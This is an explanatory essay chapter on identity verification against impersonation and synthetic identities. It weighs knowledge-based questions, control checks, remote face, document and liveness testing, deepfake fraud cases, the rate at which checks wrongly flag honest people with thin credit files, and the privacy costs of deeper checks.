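According to the IRS (2015), criminals made about 200,000 attempts between February and May of that year to pass an identity check that asked for five personal details, a code and several supposedly private facts, and more than 100,000 succeeded. Even if every genuine taxpayer passed, a pass was at most about twice as likely for a genuine taxpayer as for one of these impersonators, a likelihood ratio of about 2.

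The number of known victims kept growing. In August 2015, the Journal of Accountancy reported a new IRS count of 334,000 taxpayers. *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen IRS's Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), a summary of an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives an estimate of 724,000 accounts. The auditors also found that the IRS had not monitored its logs properly. In July 2014, one user tried to get through the authentication process 902 times in 24 hours.

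Koskinen testified that the IRS had paid about $39 million in refunds on 13,000 suspect tax returns, although some of those returns might have come from the real taxpayers. The criminals had stolen the transcripts by answering questions about the taxpayers' pasts, and they could also use the information in them to write more convincing false returns the following year.

Two years later, hackers stole data from Equifax, a credit bureau whose files organisations used to write such questions. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) reviewed what six federal agencies were doing about the risk:

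| Agency | Use of knowledge-based verification in 2019 |
|---|---|
| IRS | Had stopped using it for Get Transcript |
| General Services Administration | Had stopped using it for Login.gov, a shared sign-in service |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Still used it for some people |
| Social Security Administration | Intended to reduce or end it, without a specific plan |
| Postal Service | Intended to reduce or end it, without a specific plan |
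| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Had no plan to reduce or end it |

Officials objected that the alternatives were expensive and that some people lacked a suitable mobile phone. GAO now lists all six of its recommendations as implemented, but in four of them it only asked an agency to make a plan. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal health insurance marketplace, produced its plan in October 2023. A year later, the marketplace's website still showed GAO's fictitious applicants questions based on credit reports.

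Those questions did stop the fictitious applicants at first, so such questions can work fairly well against a hastily invented person but badly against someone who has a real person's stolen file.

### What the American and British rules allow

Temoshok and colleagues forbid using knowledge-based verification to establish that an applicant owns an identity. But they allow it in fraud management, the additional checks that look for signs of deception.

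A bank could reasonably treat wrong answers as a reason to investigate without treating correct answers as proof, if wrong answers are more informative than correct ones. Suppose 90% of genuine applicants answer correctly and, as in the IRS case, 50% of impersonators do too. Correct answers then multiply the odds that an applicant is genuine by only 1.8, while wrong answers divide them by 5.

The November 2024 version of the British guide still gives credit for correct answers. On its verification scale, which goes up to 4, an applicant can score 1 by answering questions about facts that do not change, and 2 by answering several "dynamic" questions, whose answers change over time. A basic comparison between the applicant's face and a photograph also scores 2.

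The guide doesn't let an organisation base its questions on public information or on anything the applicant has already supplied during the check. The best questions must concern information that nobody outside the person's immediate family could get without breaking the law. This is a rather weak safeguard against criminals, although the guide also rules out answers that the organisation knows are available on the dark web.

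In practice, the two countries' rules differ less than this suggests. The guide's example of a dynamic question asks for a code sent with a zero-value payment to the claimed person's bank account. The applicant has to log in to read the code, so the question tests access to the account more than knowledge of the person's life. Temoshok and colleagues accept a very similar test for verification but do not call it knowledge-based.

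### Checks that test control

A control check requires the applicant to use something that the right person should have, such as a phone, an account or a face, so knowing everything in that person's records is not enough to pass.

| Check | What it proves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A code sent to an address or phone number already on record | The applicant can get messages sent there | Someone has taken over the number, opened her post or persuaded her to read out the code |
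| Login to an existing account | The applicant can enter the account | Someone has stolen the login details or opened the account in her name |
| A small bank transfer | The applicant can see the account's transactions | Someone else has access to the account |
| A face comparison | The applicant's face resembles the photograph | The document is forged, the two people look alike or the video is fake |
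| A call to a known number | Whoever answers there confirms the request | The number on record is wrong, or someone else controls the phone |

The value of the first and last checks depends on where the organisation got the address or number. A code sent to the phone number on the application form shows only that the applicant has a phone. If the number comes from a record that predates the application, an impersonator needs access to the victim's phone as well as her details. A recent change to that record should also raise suspicion.

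Temoshok and colleagues accept codes sent by post or phone for verification at their lower two levels, but not by email. A code must have at least six digits, so a single guess has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Codes sent to a phone expire after ten minutes. They also recommend checking whether the phone number has recently moved to a new device and how long the account has existed.

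Suppose that 95% of genuine applicants can return the code, but only 5% of well-informed impersonators can. A correct code then has a likelihood ratio of 19. It raises the odds that our applicant is genuine from 98 to 1 to about 1,860 to 1, which no number of matching records could do in this example.

A second control check may add much less. Suppose the bank also asks her to log in to another account, which 95% of genuine applicants can do. People often use the same phone to receive codes and log in to accounts, so perhaps 80% of the impersonators who can get the code can also log in. The combined ratio is then only about 23.

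Control checks are also weak evidence that a person exists, because whoever created a synthetic identity controls its phone and bank account. A bank therefore needs to check both the identity's history and the applicant's control of its accounts. But comparing the applicant with an issuer's own record, such as the photograph in a signed credential, can help establish both that the person exists and that the applicant is that person.

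The victim of an impersonation can at least report it. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to send a notice to each accepted applicant's validated address, with instructions for disputing the decision. If the address belongs to the person being impersonated, they may learn about the fraud before the first bill arrives.

### How well remote face and document checks work

Online, a bank sees only the pictures it receives, so a face comparison does not tie an identity directly to a body. The bank has to decide whether the identity document is genuine, whether the face matches the photograph on it, and whether the camera is filming a live person, which is called a liveness check.

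The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for all three in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The table shows how many systems accepted impostors or fakes at rates within DHS's limits.

| Task | Systems tested | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish the applicant from other people in the same demographic group | 16 | 7 |
| Detect fraudulent identity documents | 7 | 2 |
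| Detect fake faces, with the applicant's active participation | 6 | 3 |
| Detect fake faces without it | 12 | 1 |

The face-matching results look worse than they would if impostors were chosen at random. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that false matches were 11 times as common on the median system when the impostor and victim were demographically similar. Even so, one vendor said its system made only 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. An impersonator with many stolen identities to choose from will presumably pick a victim who looks like them.

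The document results were the worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. If it had checked equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent documents, a document it accepted would probably have been fake. However, the best system met DHS's stricter goal for fraudulent documents.

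Liveness checks also varied widely in effectiveness. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that one active system missed none of the attacks, while the only passive system within the limit missed 1.7%. But these tests are not a good guide to how well the checks detect AI-generated material. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 DHS was expanding its tests to target deepfakes and AI-generated IDs explicitly.

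An impostor can also inject video, which reaches the bank in place of the picture from the applicant's camera. Temoshok and colleagues consider all remote identity checks vulnerable to this in some way, including video calls with trained staff. They require organisations to look for signs that the video did not come from a real camera and to ask for random movements during video calls, but acknowledge that liveness checks cannot stop every such attack. A bank has much more control over the picture when it uses its own camera in a branch.

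*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that prompts users to make random movements and checks for visual signs of a fake face. Six volunteers took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions with a live, injected face swap. The system missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

Passing this test would multiply the odds that an applicant was genuine by about 32. The estimate is uncertain, because one more missed attack would have reduced it to about 21. Firc and colleagues also used only two face-swap programs and left out sessions where the participant ran out of time.

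The random movements seemed to help. On the scale used in the Telegram test, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, one detector scored 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 while they moved. Some movements helped more than others, so a bank can't assume that any movement it requests will be enough.

Other tests suggest that results depend heavily on the product. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images, and fewer than half scored above 0.6 on the same scale. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, found that deepfakes got past eight of ten providers. These providers were checking age rather than identity, but a system that accepts a fake face can't reliably check either.

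By contrast, Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia's product blocked every injection attack in a laboratory test. This is encouraging, but the product could still fail. A system that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking 100 in a row, and new attacks may differ from those the laboratory tried.

### A video call full of colleagues

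Impersonators also target employees who can send money. In the best-known case, which Firc and colleagues cite as an example, a finance worker transferred about $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The worker was in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup, and the call took place in early 2024.

According to Hong Kong police, the worker was at first suspicious of a message about a secret transaction. But the call also included fake versions of several colleagues, and the worker stopped being suspicious because their faces were familiar.

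The employee had in effect carried out a consistency check. The message, the finance chief and the other colleagues agreed with one another, but one group of fraudsters controlled them all. Like Margaux Blanchard's six bylines, they should not have counted as separate confirmations.

Looking more closely at the faces would probably not have been a reliable defence. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of how well people recognise fake face images and finds that untrained people often did little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

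The worker could have checked the request with an independent source by calling the real finance chief on a number from Arup's own directory. A second manager, required to approve the payment through a separate login, would have provided another independent check. The worker discovered the fraud only after checking with head office, and the same check before the payment could have prevented the loss.

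Losses on this scale continue. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram.

### Messages from officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. That July, news organisations reported on a State Department cable about someone who had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio and used the messaging service Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

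Checking whether a message fits a senior official's life is almost useless for detecting impersonation, because the official's job, travel, colleagues and opinions are public. So are hours of recordings of the official's voice. The display name on a messaging account is no better evidence, because whoever opens the account chooses it.

A foreign minister could have checked independently by calling Rubio's office on a number the ministry already had, or by contacting the US embassy. Replying to the message, or calling a number it supplied, would have meant asking the impersonator again. Rubio's office might fail to confirm a genuine private conversation if the staff did not know about it, but a short delay would usually do less harm than trusting the wrong person.

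### Employees with someone else's past

North Korean remote workers are a closer parallel to the bank's applicant, because employers often check a new employee's history. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The Justice Department said the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home so the workers seemed to be in the United States.

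In 2024, KnowBe4, a US security training company, hired a North Korean worker who was using a stolen identity. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 also held four video interviews and confirmed that the person on the screen matched the photograph on the application, but the applicant had supplied that photograph, a stock picture altered with AI. The company noticed the problem only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

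The photograph already held by a licensing or passport office would have been an independent source for the face. KnowBe4 could also have sent a letter to an old address for the real American, taken from records that predated the application. Delivering a laptop does not test the same thing, because the new employee chooses the delivery address. Asking the employee to collect the laptop in person and show identification would have been harder to evade, especially for someone on another continent.

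Even that check can fail if the real person is helping. Some Americans have pleaded guilty to letting remote workers abroad use their identities, and they could have shown a genuine licence with their own face on it. An employer would have to check again after the job started, preferably in person and with questions about the work, to find out that somebody else was doing it.

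## How many honest people the checks reject

A bank could stop every synthetic identity by refusing every applicant, so the share of fakes a check catches means little without its false positive rate, the share of real people it wrongly flags.

Suppose our 34-year-old applicant had moved to the United States last year. She would have a real past, but an American bank would see only a credit file a few months old, a new phone contract and a recently issued Social Security number. A synthetic identity made last year could look the same.

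### Who has little recorded history

Recent immigrants have left most of their records in another country, young adults have not had time to build many, and some older people never borrow. Someone who changes her name may have a long history that the bank can't find because it is under her old name. Nearly half of the failed Social Security checks that SentiLink analysed came from honest people whose details almost matched.

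The best US count of people without credit histories comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. In 2015 it estimated that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in December 2010. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, written with Cooper Luce, cuts that figure to 5.8%, mainly because the original data had left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The new data also give figures for December 2020:

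| Credit record | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Has a credit score | 87.5% |
| No score, because nothing has happened recently | 5.9% |
| No score, because there is too little information | 3.9% |
| No record at all | 2.7% |

About one adult in eight, or 32 million people, therefore had no score. Some of them would pass a depth check, because an inactive record can still be decades old.

The CFPB estimates the last row by subtracting the number of credit records from the number of adults. It leaves out records that contain only lenders' inquiries, as a synthetic identity's file does at first. But it counts a synthetic identity with its own accounts as an adult with a record, which lowers the estimate by one person, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 2.7%.

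The CFPB also tries to remove "fragment files", which hold part of a person's credit history that the credit bureau has failed to match to their main file. If a bank finds only the fragment, someone with twenty years of credit can look new to borrowing.

The 2025 count has no breakdown by age or immigration status. Fortune (2025) reports that Kodithala, the founder of a company that sells fraud detection to colleges, considers traditional identity checks less effective for people aged 18 to 24. Kodithala has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible.

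### Errors in credit files

A long history can contain mistakes that make a real person look suspicious. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied a nationally representative sample of people with credit histories. According to Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports* (2013), 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three national credit bureaus with help from a study associate. Of these, 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could mean worse terms for loans or insurance. After disputing the errors, 20% got at least one report changed.

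Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in credit checkup study find errors* (2024) gives a higher figure. More than 4,000 people completed its survey, and 44% of those who managed to check their reports said they found an error. But the sample was not representative, and people who suspect a mistake are probably more eager to check.

According to the National Association of Realtors, the credit bureaus' trade association rejects Consumer Reports' findings and claims an accuracy rate of 98%. The two sides may be counting different things. If each entry in a file is right 98% of the time and a file has 20 entries, about a third of all files contain at least one error.

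Many of these errors, such as a wrong balance, would not make anyone look invented, so the FTC's 20% is not an estimate of how many honest people would fail a consistency check. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) describes more worrying errors, such as "mixed files", which contain information about other people with similar names and Social Security numbers, and files that list living people as dead. If our applicant's file includes another woman's address and employer, her form will not match it even though everything she wrote is true.

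### Where to set the threshold

A bank that scores applicants has to choose the score below which it flags someone. In an illustrative pool of 1,000,000 applicants, 5,000 are fabricated and 995,000 are honest.

| | Honest applicants flagged | Fakes flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes have short histories | 5% (49,750) | 90% (4,500) | 54,250 | 8.3% |
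| Fakes have better histories, same threshold | 5% (49,750) | 30% (1,500) | 51,250 | 2.9% |
| Fakes have better histories, stricter threshold | 40% (398,000) | 90% (4,500) | 402,500 | 1.1% |

Even in the first row, the check flags 11 honest people for every fake, because honest applicants far outnumber fakes. In the second row, fabricators have given their identities longer histories, and most of the fakes score above the threshold. The bank can catch 90% of them again by raising the threshold, but many honest people have histories no better than those of the improved fakes. Compared with the second row, the higher threshold catches 3,000 more fakes and flags 348,250 more honest people, or 116 for each additional fake.

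The 5% is realistic. McKinsey's method flagged the same share of its sample, and *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) caps the false positive rate at 5% in its tests of account-opening fraud. Banks set such a limit because they lose customers when they wrongly flag people. A bank with this limit could not choose the third row and would have to let in 70% of the fakes.

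The share of fabricated applicants may be a little low. *Turning the Tables* (2022) describes a large bank where fraud made up between 0.85% and 1.5% of online account applications, depending on the month. If 1% of applicants were fabricated, they would make up 15.4% of the flags in the first row. The bank did not open accounts for applicants its system flagged.

### Why thin files become weaker evidence

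As fakes acquire longer histories, honest people make up a larger share of the applicants with thin files. Suppose 12.5% of honest applicants, or about 124,000 people, have thin files, the same as the share of US adults without a credit score. Fakes then make up 3.1% of all thin-file applicants if 80% of fakes have thin files, but 0.8% if only 20% do.

As many honest applicants have thin files as before, but a thin file is now much weaker evidence that an applicant is fake. If the share of fakes with thin files fell to 12.5%, a thin file would not help the bank identify fakes. Below that, an applicant with a thin file would be slightly less likely than average to be fake. A bank that still refused these applicants would turn away young adults and immigrants while accepting fakes with long histories.

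### Two government agencies that flagged honest people

The IRS has a similar threshold problem with impersonators who claim tax refunds in other people's names. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, reports that the agency's filters selected about 4.4 million returns in 2024. About 2.4 million were legitimate, which was more than half of those selected but only 1.4% of all the returns people filed. By late December the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 cases, which left many of the selected returns neither cleared nor confirmed.

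The audit also shows that the IRS widened some filters that had excluded returns with a certain feature, which is redacted in the public version. After the IRS removed this exclusion, the number of such returns it flagged rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The number of legitimate returns flagged increased more than sevenfold, from about 17,000 to 132,000, while the number of fraudulent or unresolved ones roughly doubled, from about 61,000 to 132,000.

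IRS officials argue that proving your identity is less trouble than becoming a victim, since the agency takes about 18 months to resolve a victim's case. This is a fair reason to accept some false positives.

The argument for these checks is weaker when there is very little fraud to find. In April 2025 the Social Security Administration began checking benefit claims made by phone. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that only two of more than 110,000 claims were highly likely to be fraudulent. The checks slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%, and the agency soon dropped the three-day hold it had placed on each claim.

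The agency reported better results from its checks on people who asked by phone to change their bank details. These checks flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers in a month. Up to 72% of the people flagged did not try again, which the agency took as a sign of fraud. Fraudsters give up when a check catches them, but honest people also give up when they find the process too hard.

### A second check instead of a refusal

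The usual reply to the threshold problem is that a low score should lead to another check instead of a refusal. The IRS already does this. In 2024 and most of 2025, it cleared 955,000 flagged returns by looking at other data, without contacting the taxpayers. This is probably the best kind of second check, because the honest person doesn't have to do anything.

If the bank has to contact the applicant, it can ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. The US General Services Administration (GSA) paid for a large test of how often honest people fail this check. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 3,991 people across the United States. Each person used their own phone to photograph their identity card and face for five commercial products, in random order. The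 researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to remove any fraudulent ones, so nearly every rejection in the results was a mistake.

| Product | Honest people rejected |
|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% |
| Badger | 14.3% |
| Wombat | 14.6% |
| Dingo | 15.8% |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% |

The study refers to the five products by pseudonyms. Dingo rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average, while Wombat rejected Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders less often. The true rejection rates may be higher, because the study left out people who gave up before trying all five products.

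A second check of this kind would still help a great deal. In the first row of the threshold table, the bank flags 49,750 honest applicants. If they did as well as the study's participants, Marmot would reject about 5,200 of them, so the bank would turn away 0.5% of its honest applicants instead of 5%. Hedgehog would reject about 26,400. With the stricter threshold in the third row, even Marmot would reject about 41,800.

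The study did not measure how many fakes the products accepted. The federal guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues allow automated document checks to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. At the limit for fraudulent documents, 450 of the 4,500 flagged fakes would get past the document check.

Some people can hardly use these products. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people and an analysis of Reddit discussions. It found that checks designed for sighted people push blind users towards less secure alternatives, so a badly designed second check can harm security as well as access.

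A bank can also have staff review the difficult cases, but people may struggle with the same cases as the software. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) asked volunteers to examine pairs of faces that commercial programs had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of these errors, but fewer when the program was on a stricter setting, presumably because the errors that get past a strict program are also the hardest for people.

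### What second checks achieve and cost

American community colleges provide some evidence that second checks stop fakes. They accept nearly everyone, and fraudsters enrol invented or impersonated "ghost students" to collect financial aid. ABC7's *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid* reports that after Cerritos College in California introduced new vetting and live verification, only one ghost student got as far as seeking aid, worth about $5,000. That count includes only the ghost students the college detected. The much larger Los Angeles district spends about half a million dollars a year keeping them out.

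At City College of San Francisco, the checks flagged 2,459 of 28,058 students in autumn 2025, according to The Guardsman's *City College Strengthens Defense Against 'Ghost Students'*. The college confirmed financial aid fraud in only 112 cases, but many of the others may have been ghost students who never got any money. The Guardsman's *CCSF and State Officials Block Over 25,000 Fraudulent Enrollments* reports that the college now wrongly flags 1% of legitimate students, down from 3%. If the 1% rate applies to the autumn 2025 students, at most about 280 of the 2,459 flagged were honest.

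Britain's experience with record checks was worse. GOV.UK Verify, a government sign-in service that has since closed, used private companies to compare applicants' details with sources such as credit histories, passport records and driving licence records. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) found that 48% of applicants signed up successfully, against a projected 90%. Some of the other 52% probably made mistakes or lost patience, so 52% is not the false positive rate. But only 38% of people claiming Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, could prove their identity online. The welfare department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years checking the rest by hand.

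Verify paid its companies more than £20 on average for each new user. At £20 a check, examining every flagged applicant in the threshold example would cost about £240 for each fake flagged in the first row and £1,800 in the third. Both are small compared with the $28,600 that lenders lost on each invented person in the largest known ring. Cost alone would therefore not stop a bank from using second checks, even at the stricter threshold, but 398,000 honest people would have to go through them.

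Honest people whom the checks reject also need someone to help them. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who runs an independent office inside the IRS, reports that taxpayers made 2.4 million calls to the phone line for returns held over suspected identity theft, and that the IRS answered 19% of them. The year before, about 1.5 million IRS requests to verify identity were still unanswered at the end of the filing season, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* (2025). Some of those who didn't respond were thieves, but others were probably honest people who missed the letter or could not get through.

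### Vouching, small limits and redress

When an honest applicant has no records to check, someone who knows her may be able to vouch for her. Temoshok and colleagues recommend two kinds of help. A trusted referee is a trained staff member who can consider unusual evidence, such as a marriage certificate that explains a change of surname. An applicant reference is someone from the applicant's life, perhaps a social worker, who confirms who she is. The organisation must check the reference's identity at least as strictly as it would have checked the applicant's.

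The guidelines set out these rules but give no figures on how often people vouch for someone who does not exist. A synthetic customer who has passed the checks could vouch for the next one, much as older synthetic identities lend their credit history to newer ones. A bank could limit this by allowing each person to vouch for only two others, and by not letting anyone who got in through a reference vouch for someone else. In a ring of 7,000 invented people, at least 2,334 would then have to get in without a reference, and each reference would create a link that the bank could investigate.

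A bank can also accept applicants with thin files but limit how much they can borrow at first. In the second row of the threshold table, 3,500 fakes get in. If each eventually took $28,600, the bank would lose about $100 million, whereas with a $500 limit it would lose at most $1.75 million. The limit works well against fraudsters who spend everything at once, but much less well against patient ones, who expect to start small and will behave well until the bank raises the limit. Some organisations can't use this approach. A government agency, for example, cannot sensibly pay someone a small fraction of a pension while it waits to see how they behave.

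People need a way to challenge mistakes. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to provide a complaints process that is easy to find and use, and to assess whether it works. The FTC's study suggests that disputes can correct many errors, since 26% of participants found an error and 20% got a report changed, although they had expert help.

An honest applicant may also not have enough time to get a rejection reversed. City College cut the time that dropped students had to prove their identity from seven days to three. This frees places in full classes sooner, but an honest student who does not check their email over a long weekend could lose their place.

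### The privacy cost of deeper checks

A bank needs more information to tell an honest thin file from a fabricated one, and it has to collect that information before it knows who is honest. In the threshold example, it would examine 199 honest people for every fake. McKinsey's demonstration used more than 22,000 data fields. People with thin files bear more of this burden because the bank will ask them for documents, photographs and the names of people who know them.

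Collecting more data can also help fraudsters. Criminals can use details stolen from one organisation to get more from another, as they did in the attack on the IRS's transcript service. A breach mainly helps impersonators, who need a real person's history, but it also supplies the real Social Security numbers used in many synthetic identities. If a bank adds ten more facts to its check and criminals steal them, the next bank to ask for those facts will learn less from a correct answer.

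This objection is strongest against checks that copy data into new databases. Credit bureaus and government agencies already hold much of the information, and a bank that asks one of them a yes-or-no question adds little to what a hacker could steal. Temoshok and colleagues limit organisations to the minimum personal information they need to check identity, prevent fraud and decide what an applicant may access. A company also need not keep the data it checks, as in the GSA study, where vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. But a short retention period makes some fraud harder to find, because a bank that deletes an applicant's phone number and device details cannot compare them with those of later applicants.
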